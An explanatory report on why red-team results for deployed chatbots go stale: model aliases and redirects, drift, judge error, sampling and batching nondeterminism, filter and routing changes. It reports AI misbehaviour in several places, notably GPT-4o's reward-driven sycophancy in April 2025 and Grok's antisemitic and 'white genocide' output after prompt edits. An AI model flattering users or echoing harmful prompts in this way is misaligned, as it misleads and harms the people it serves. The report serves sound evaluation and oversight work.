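# How deployed chatbots change after testing: model updates, cached responses, drift and re-testing

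## What a red-team result describes and what can change after it

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it misbehave, so that its operators learn its weaknesses before hostile users do. To test a chatbot, red teamers write prompts meant to draw out content it should refuse to produce, and record which prompts succeed. This record is the red-team result, and it describes one system in one configuration on one date. Companies, auditors and regulators may rely on it for months, and the chatbot can change in that time without anyone telling them.

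Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot built on a language model that it rents from an AI provider. In March, the bank's testers try 200 attack prompts once each, and six succeed. One of the unsuccessful prompts asks for a message impersonating the bank's fraud department, which the chatbot refuses to write. In June, somebody sends the same prompt and gets the message, although the bank has changed nothing. The provider may have replaced the model or loosened a filter. It is also possible that nobody changed anything, and that the chatbot would have complied in March too if the testers had sent the prompt fifty times.

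*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes an audit result as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". Facchini tested language models for bias in screening venture-capital pitches. Of the four models audited in September 2025, two were out of service a year later, and a third was no longer available through the route the audit had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed.

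### The served system

The model name on a test report covers only part of what the testers tested. *Version Drift*, in the newsletter tairc, argues that they tested a configuration, meaning an exact model release together with the instructions, settings, tools, data sources and filters around it. Together these make up the served system, which produces the answer a user sees. The table follows one request to the bank's chatbot through this system. The order of the steps differs between products, and many also place a filter ahead of the model.

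| Step | What happens to the request | Who usually controls it | How a change can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response cache | The system looks for a finished answer to the same or a similar question and, if it finds one, returns it without running the model | The bank or a software supplier | Old answers stay in the store, or someone clears it |
| Routing | Software picks the model and the machines that will handle the request | The provider, sometimes the bank | Requests go to a smaller model at busy times |
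| Instructions | Software puts standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of the customer's words | The bank; in consumer chatbots, the provider | Someone rewrites a line |
| Retrieval and tools | A search of a document store, the retrieval index, adds passages to the model's input; tools may add live data | The bank and its data sources | Someone adds, edits or deletes a document |
| Model | The weights, the numbers set in training, turn the input into an answer | The provider | New weights, or the same weights at lower numerical precision |
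| Output filter | A classifier, often a smaller model, checks the answer and can block it | The provider, the hosting company or the bank | Someone moves the threshold for blocking |

The steps also affect one another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, safety classifiers can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.2, and a developer can have the declined request run again on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. If the developer does this, a change to the classifier can change which model answers. Filtering can also differ between hosts. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but the filter is absent when a customer buys the same models directly from OpenAI. A red-team result from one host may therefore be wrong for the other even on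 the day of the test.

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. Changes to the model layer alter or compress the weights, while changes to the system layer alter the instructions, filters, retrieval, tools or routing. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's consumer chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. They argue that current regulation applies mostly to the model, while many of the changes happen in the system around it.

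### Names and kinds of change

Software that calls a provider's model names the model in each request. The name can be a snapshot, which is meant to denote one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider may point at newer models over time. Snapshots and aliases can look alike. Anthropic describes `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. The company says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Outsiders have to trust such assurances, because Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined lets an external party verify that the system answering a request is the one its safety report describes.

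Drift is any change over time in how a served system behaves. Facchini distinguishes two mechanisms by whether the model name still refers to the same model. In version drift it does, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for instance with new hardware, a different safety filter or new default settings. In product drift the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects the name or removes it. Drift can also occur without any action by the provider, for example when the bank adds new pages to its own document store, so the two mechanisms don't cover every case.

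A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. The term concerns disclosure, so it can overlap with the other terms. A retirement announced six months ahead is product drift but not a silent update, while an unannounced filter change is both version drift and a silent update. It is seldom possible to tell from the answers alone which mechanism caused a change. Facchini saw a different pattern under the same name and claimed only that the output under that name had changed.

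### Attack success rates and judges

The usual summary of a red-team test is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produced the harmful output, as confirmed by a judge. The bank's rate in March was 6 out of 200, or 3%. The judge may be a person, but tests with thousands of answers mostly use a judge model, a language model that classifies each answer as harmful or not.

Two tests can share this name and measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine published comparisons in which one side counts a single try per prompt and the other counts a prompt as broken if any of 392 tries succeeds. For a prompt that works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

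$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

So a system that nobody has touched can score 1% under the first rule and 98% under the second.

Judges also make mistakes, and these shift the rate in a predictable way. Write $\alpha$ for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that testers should expect to measure as

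$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

If 3% of attacks truly succeed, and a judge catches 90% of those successes but wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.97, or about 6.6%. More than half of the counted successes are then false. A new judge that wrongly flags only 1% would lower the measured rate to 3.7%, and anyone comparing the two reports would conclude that the chatbot had become much safer. tairc calls this evaluation drift, meaning a change in the score caused by a change in the test. Using the same judge throughout does not fully remove the problem, because its error rates can differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

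### Why an unchanged system gives varying answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software then draws a token at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called the temperature, $T$. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula:

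$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If only two tokens are possible, and the one that begins a refusal scores 2 while the one that begins a compliant answer scores 0, the software picks the compliant one about 12% of the time at temperature 1 and about 2% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token. Testers often choose that setting to get repeatable results, but some current models do not offer it. Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. For the earlier model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires developers to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it out.

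If a provider lets the tester set a seed, the starting number for the random draws, the draws become repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this removes the variation that comes from sampling but not the variation that comes from the model's arithmetic. The provider can also put a different model behind the same name, even when the tester uses a seed or temperature 0.

The arithmetic varies because computers round. In ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the variation in answers to changes in batch size, rather than to the usual explanation that a graphics chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles many users'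 requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can change the answer to an identical question.

The company asked one large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 going on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. A separate timing test took 42 seconds with them and 26 without. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026),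 but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), from October, still treats changing batches as a normal feature of serving. The number and type of graphics chips also affect the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the largest effects in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought that follows.

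For red teaming, the change that matters most is from refusal to compliance, and batching alone rarely causes it. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts under different batch conditions on three small models. Automatic scoring found a changed verdict in 0.51% of the safety cases. Kadadekar then had 63 candidate changes checked by hand, and only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 candidates, 22 changed again on standard serving software and none did with batch-invariant routines.

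Sampling has a much larger effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance). Even at temperature 0 the share was 5% to 12%, far above Kadadekar's figure. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Larsen counts a prompt as having flipped if any one of its five runs gets a different verdict, including a shift to or from a partial answer, and a judge model assigned the verdicts. On human review, most of Kadadekar's candidate flips turned out to be scoring errors. But the variation at ordinary temperatures is too large to be explained this way. For one of Larsen's models, a single answer at temperature 1 matched the verdict from repeated sampling only about 90% of the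 time. The bank's one refusal in March was therefore weak evidence about that prompt.

### Telling a change from chance

Two runs of the same test on an unchanged system can give different results. That difference is the noise floor, and a change must exceed it to count as drift. Testers usually check this with a significance test. Suppose that in June the bank's testers draw another 200 prompts from the same collection and 18 get through, which is 9% compared with March's 3%. One simple test pools the 400 outcomes, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and repeats this thousands of times. About 2% of the splits produce a gap of six percentage points or more. That share is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance separated the two runs. Testers choose a significance level in advance, often 0.05, and treat a p-value below it as evidence of a real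 difference.

A p-value of 0.02 means that if the system had not changed, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 2% of the time. It is not the probability that the system stayed the same. When there is no change, about one comparison in twenty will still give a p-value below 0.05. A large p-value doesn't prove that the system is stable, because a small test can miss a real change.

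A confidence interval shows how precisely a test has measured a rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a common choice, is roughly 1.4% to 6.4% for the March result and 5.8% to 13.8% for June. Over many repeated tests, intervals built this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Testing more prompts narrows the interval. Larsen tested 876 prompts and found that 27.3% drew more than one verdict from one of the models, with an interval of 24.4% to 30.3%. Neither a confidence interval nor a p-value identifies the cause of a change, since replacing the judge can produce a small p-value just as replacing the model can.

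### Two ways a result expires

A result can become outdated because the system changes, by any of the routes in the table, or because attackers improve while the system stays the same. Time alone does not invalidate it. New attack techniques appear regularly, and some work on models that providers have already released. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) describes one. If only the attacks have improved, the bank's 3% is still accurate for the prompts its testers used in March, but it understates what an attacker can do in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that providers may also modify a model in response to new attacks.

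By repeating the March prompts, the bank can detect a change in the system but not an improvement in the attackers. If the model and prompts are the same, the bank will measure close to 3% again, however well the newer attacks work.

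## Model names and the changing models behind them

A provider can change a chatbot most thoroughly by replacing its model. The bank's testers recorded a model name in their March report, and the bank's software sends that name with every request, but the provider decides which model the name refers to.

### From a name to a model

When a request arrives, the provider's software looks up the model name in a directory. If the name is an alias, the directory points to the snapshot the provider has currently chosen for it. According to its Gemini API changelog, Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to `gemini-3-flash-preview` on 21 January 2026 and to the newly released `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May. A customer who tested the alias in April was therefore using a different model in June.

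A snapshot name should always lead to the same weights, but providers retire snapshots sooner or later. The provider may then let requests for the old name fail, which is a nuisance, but the customer at least learns that the tested model is gone. Or the provider may redirect the name to a successor, in which case the software keeps working and the customer may not notice the change.

Google redirected `gemini-3.7-flash` in this way. It released the model for general use on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year, and released `gemini-3.8-flash` on 2 September. On 8 October, Google deprecated the older model (marked it for retirement) and announced that it was routing all requests for it to the newer one. It redirected `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash` the same day. Google had not warned of either redirect in earlier changelog entries. By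 mid-October, a September red-team result for `gemini-3.7-flash` therefore described a model that Gemini API customers could no longer reach by that name. Facchini notes that Google disclosed the substitution in its changelog but not in the model's responses, where an auditor would need it.

A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same either. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April 2025. From 6 May the name pointed to the next preview, dated 05-06, and from 26 June it pointed to the finished `gemini-2.5-pro`, making three models under one dated name in less than twelve weeks. The word "preview" should have made customers cautious, but someone who saw only the date could easily have assumed the version was fixed.

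A content hash ties the name to the model more tightly. A hash function turns a model's files into a short string of characters, and changing any part of the files would almost certainly change the string. Replicate, a company that hosts models, uses these strings to identify the versions it serves. Abraham and Bucknall found that customers can still call older versions by their hashes. A tester can therefore record the hash in a report and request the same version months later.

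A response often includes a field naming the model that answered. The provider fills in this field, so testers can use it to spot a redirect that the provider reports there, but not to rule one out.

### Ten releases under one name

From May 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek served a series of models under the same name, `deepseek-chat`. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log*. The last row shows an eleventh model, released after those nineteen months.

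| Date of entry | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
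| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91, to the announced end of the name |

Five of the ten releases lasted nine weeks or less. A team that tested `deepseek-chat` throughout September 2025 would have tested three models and might have reported the results as if they came from one. From August 2025, the name also referred to only one mode of each model, the one that answers without a long chain of reasoning first.

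DeepSeek disclosed each of these updates with a version and a date, so anyone who knows the day of an old test can look up which model it covered. The entries are less helpful for judging whether the old result still holds. DeepSeek reported, for example, that the March 2025 release raised the score on a mathematics competition test from 39.6 to 59.4, but none of the ten entries gives a refusal rate or a safety test result.

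DeepSeek's newer model names include version numbers, but the models behind them have changed too. In April 2026 `deepseek-v4-flash` referred to a preview model. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a model of the same size and architecture that it had post-trained again. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers, including what it refuses, so this was a substantial change for red-team results. On 10 September the company retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. The July update applied only to the API, and DeepSeek did not change the models in its app or on its website. For a time, a test of the public chatbot would therefore not have covered the model that other companies were building on.

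### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who use a consumer chatbot have even less control, since they generally can't ask for a snapshot. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. An update in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what happened.

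The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health and emotional over-reliance on the chatbot.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The balance between the signals shapes how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main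 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users. These users seemed to like the update, but the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the training had begun to reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the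 model felt that it was slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a single week, a person who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have used the earlier version, the update, the update with a changed system prompt, and then the earlier version again. A test result from mid-April would have gone out of date with the update and, at least with respect to the model itself, become current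 again after the rollback.

OpenAI had expected the update's effects to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. It admitted that its release notes contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle updates, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Re-testing can miss this kind of fault. An outside team that repeated a standard set of harmful requests that weekend might well have found nothing unusual, because the fault appeared in conversations with ordinary users who were not attacking the model.

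### Can an outsider connect a safety report to a model?

OpenAI explained the April update publicly. Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to find out how much providers routinely disclose. It covers nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that serve models from several developers, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Replicate. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosts.

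One rater answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and supported each score with a dated source passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the providers. Where every provider scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result, which makes those zeros fairly credible as statements about public documents. The finer distinctions depend more on one person's reading, since nobody has measured how far a second rater would agree. A low score also means only that a company has not disclosed something, and the company may still keep careful internal records.

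All nine providers include version or date identifiers in their API model names. But only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to, so most customers who use an alias can't simply look up which snapshot they are getting. Seven of the providers also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using.

Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results but don't identify the exact model that produced them. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, whereas the API offers snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report to indicate which snapshot produced the scores. A customer who wants to repeat OpenAI's tests therefore can't be sure of testing the same model.

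Anthropic is the only one of the nine that identifies the model it evaluated as a snapshot that customers can call, and even this counts as only partial on the scorecard. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These maximums are useful as cautious estimates of what the model could do, but they do not describe what customers receive.

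In a criminal case, a chain of custody is a record of who has held a piece of evidence, so that a court can be confident it is the item the police collected. Abraham and Bucknall borrow the term for the link between a response and the evaluation of the system behind it. An outsider can't verify this link at any of the nine. Naming the snapshot establishes part of it, but the outsider would also need some way to confirm that the weights, instructions and filters behind the response match those in the evaluation.

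*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports a similar result for 13 providers, seven of them model developers and six of them hosts. None met the full chain-of-custody criterion in its public documentation. The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems:

- They looked at safety responses that redirect the user without refusing outright, which a simple count of refusals would miss.
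- They compared different endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests, that all offered DeepSeek V3.
- They compared behaviour in different languages within a single deployment.
- They repeated prompts over 30 days at settings meant to remove randomness.

Behaviour varied with the type of response, the serving context, the language and time. The paper rightly does not attribute these differences to particular causes. Even with random sampling turned off, changing batch sizes can affect rounding, so a different answer on day 20 need not mean that anyone had replaced the model. An unchanged model can also behave differently across languages. The probes do show that a tester can conclude little from a change in behaviour when no public record connects the served system to a specific evaluated version.

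### Notice periods and contracts

Customers can prepare for a model's replacement if they hear of it in time. Facchini examined the commitments made by OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the host Together AI in their documentation, policies and terms of use as of 29 October 2026. He sorted 43 passages into categories with the help of a language model and checked each against its source, but no second person coded them. For the five companies that have their own entries in his comparison, the table compares the minimum notice promised with what happened to a model in his study.

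| Provider or host | Minimum notice for generally available models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for `mistral-large-2411`, which it retired on 31 May 2026 |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months for `gemini-2.0-flash`, which it shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | `claude-fable-5-1` remains in service, with no retirement before 1 September 2027 |
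| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | It removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May 2026; the documents give only the removal date |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice promised with the notice given, the provider gave half of what it had promised. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and there is at least one counterexample. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` on 1 April 2027, giving the full six months' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also allows a faster timeline where safety or compliance requires it, though Facchini found no stated reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1.

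Google's changelog records a case that Facchini does not discuss. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 9 March, and on 9 March it pointed that name at `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Customers had eleven days' notice. By October, Google was promising two weeks' notice for preview models in its documentation, but it may not have made that promise yet in February.

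These promises are legally weak. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. All the contracts reserve the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day promise appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and a provider can edit its documentation at any time. OpenAI's terms let customers leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, which gives them some protection against a worse product but doesn't preserve the model they tested.

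All of the promised periods are well short of a year, so a customer who tests once a year can lose the tested model between rounds even if the provider keeps its promise. Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. A chatbot may therefore still be using a model that the provider's page lists as retired.

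### What a fixed name can secure

Despite these gaps, it makes a large difference whether software requests a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI will shut down `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in January 2027, 21 months after the date in its name. In a slightly shorter period, `deepseek-chat` went through ten releases. Customers who chose the snapshot avoided such wholesale replacement, provided that OpenAI kept the same model under that name. They also know the date by which they must choose and test a successor. Users of an alias may get no such warning, and Facchini notes that Mistral explicitly tells them the model can change without notice.

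Replicate's content hashes go further, and they weaken the argument that the missing links are technically infeasible. Abraham and Bucknall regard them as evidence that a commercial service can bind a name to an unchanging model. But a customer who can't obtain the files and recompute the hash still relies on the host's assurance that it ran those files. Providers that keep their weights secret could publish hashes too, but outsiders would need a trusted auditor or special hardware to confirm that the hash matched the model that answered. A hash of the model's files also doesn't cover a filter or document store that someone else has added around the model.

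A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Old models could therefore be tested again, for instance to investigate a past incident, but the commitment does not give customers access to them.

Even while a snapshot is in service, its name guarantees less than many testers assume. Four of the six companies in Facchini's analysis offer fixed names, and only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same. That promise covers the weights, but Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change. It tells developers that if a previously stable model ID begins to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure.

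## Changes to filters, prompts and servers while the model stays the same

The infrastructure around a model, including its filters, prompts and servers, handles every request before and after the model's weights do. Providers change this infrastructure often, and a change can alter what a chatbot refuses, just as a new model can. They have publicly explained several such changes, mostly after something went wrong.

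### System instructions

The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed chatbot to change, because it is only text. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that editing it can change behaviour quickly without a full update. An edit can affect safety even if it doesn't mention safety. Post-training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an instruction to be blunt or entertaining can make the model less likely to refuse them.

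*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions changed how Grok behaved. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users found a new line in its system prompt, which anyone could read. The line instructed the model to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. According to Fortune, an xAI cofounder said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. The company removed it after users complained.

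At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again without authorisation. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users shared screenshots. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In the statement, xAI didn't say how long the altered prompt had been live.

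Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of the July incident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update upstream of the bot began adding an old set of instructions to Grok's input. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the exchange engaging. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting in that direction. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. Its engineers found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which one causes an effect.

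A red-team test on 6 July would have missed the problem because the extra instructions were not there yet. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other service, so testers using the company's API during the incident would have reached a system without those instructions. On X, a standard list of isolated harmful requests might have revealed little, since xAI traced much of the behaviour to Grok matching earlier posts in a thread. After the repair, the company simulated the threads that had triggered the behaviour. Publishing the prompt is only a partial safeguard, because readers can't tell whether other code adds lines before the request reaches the model.

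Less dramatic edits can also have measurable effects. ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a blog summary of an account by Anthropic, reports that one line in a system prompt caused a 3% drop in an evaluation. The line was one of three changes behind a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. None of the three affected the API. The evaluation measured quality rather than refusals, but the incident shows how a test of the API can miss a change that every user of the product receives.

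### Safety filters

A provider can also retrain a safety filter, or move its threshold for blocking, without touching the main model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Because the safeguards differ, a red-team result for one would be misleading if applied to the other.

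Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because the order barred foreign nationals and the company could not check nationality in real time. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The announcement describes this change to the filter but mentions no change to the model's weights.

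A June test using Amazon's technique would therefore have overstated the risk from that technique in July. A June test of harmless requests would have underestimated false alarms in July, because the new classifier, as Anthropic acknowledged, flagged ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Users noticed within days, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. The coding complaints fit the new classifier, but the biology complaints are harder to attribute to it, because it dealt with cybersecurity and Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions from the start.

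The 99% figure also depends on what counts as success. When the classifier blocked a request, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, which the company took as evidence that the technique exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. A tester who counts every blocked request as a failed attack could get a very different result from one who judges the text that reaches the user, depending on how often Opus 4.8 complied.

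On 7 August Anthropic loosened a different filter, the classifier that blocks biology content. It rewrote the rules for what to block, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. By then the fallback model was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. A team that tested biology prompts in July would have tested mainly the filter and the fallback model, because Fable 5 answered so few of them. Fable 5 answered many more after the update, and the July results were a poor guide to those answers.

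A filter can also hide a weakness in the model behind it. Suppose a model would comply with 40 of 200 attack prompts, and a filter blocks 38 of those 40 answers. Testers then measure two successful attacks, a rate of 1%. If somebody switches the filter off, the rate rises to 20%, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Testers can anticipate this only if they record whether the model or the filter stopped each attack.

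Users could at least see when a fallback occurred. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that Anthropic intended to be invisible, aimed at requests about developing frontier language models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of three methods:

- changing the prompt;
- adding steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction;
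- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the policy in its system card, the safety report published with a model, but a tester whose prompt triggered one of the measures would have received a deliberately weakened answer with no sign that it had been weakened. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". In a statement that Willison also quotes, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.

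### Routing between models and servers

A fallback is one form of routing. More generally, if a share $r$ of requests goes to a second model or group of servers, the attack success rate that testers should expect is

$$s = (1-r)\,s_1 + r\,s_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the success rates on the first and second routes. The overall rate can therefore change because $r$ changes, even if neither model does.

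In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this bug and two others that overlapped with it. The table gives the dates for Anthropic's own API, and its last column shows how far each bug reached customers of Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Bug | Models and dates | Effect at other hosts |
|---|---|---|
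| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September and complete by 16 September | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| A configuration error corrupted the output | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | None |
| A fault in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; probably Opus 3 until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | None |

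The bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so the system was likely to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

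The bugs affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, and the share peaked at 16% near the end. Chauvin and colleagues describe the bugs as undetected for weeks despite this peak. Both facts are correct, but they concern different periods.

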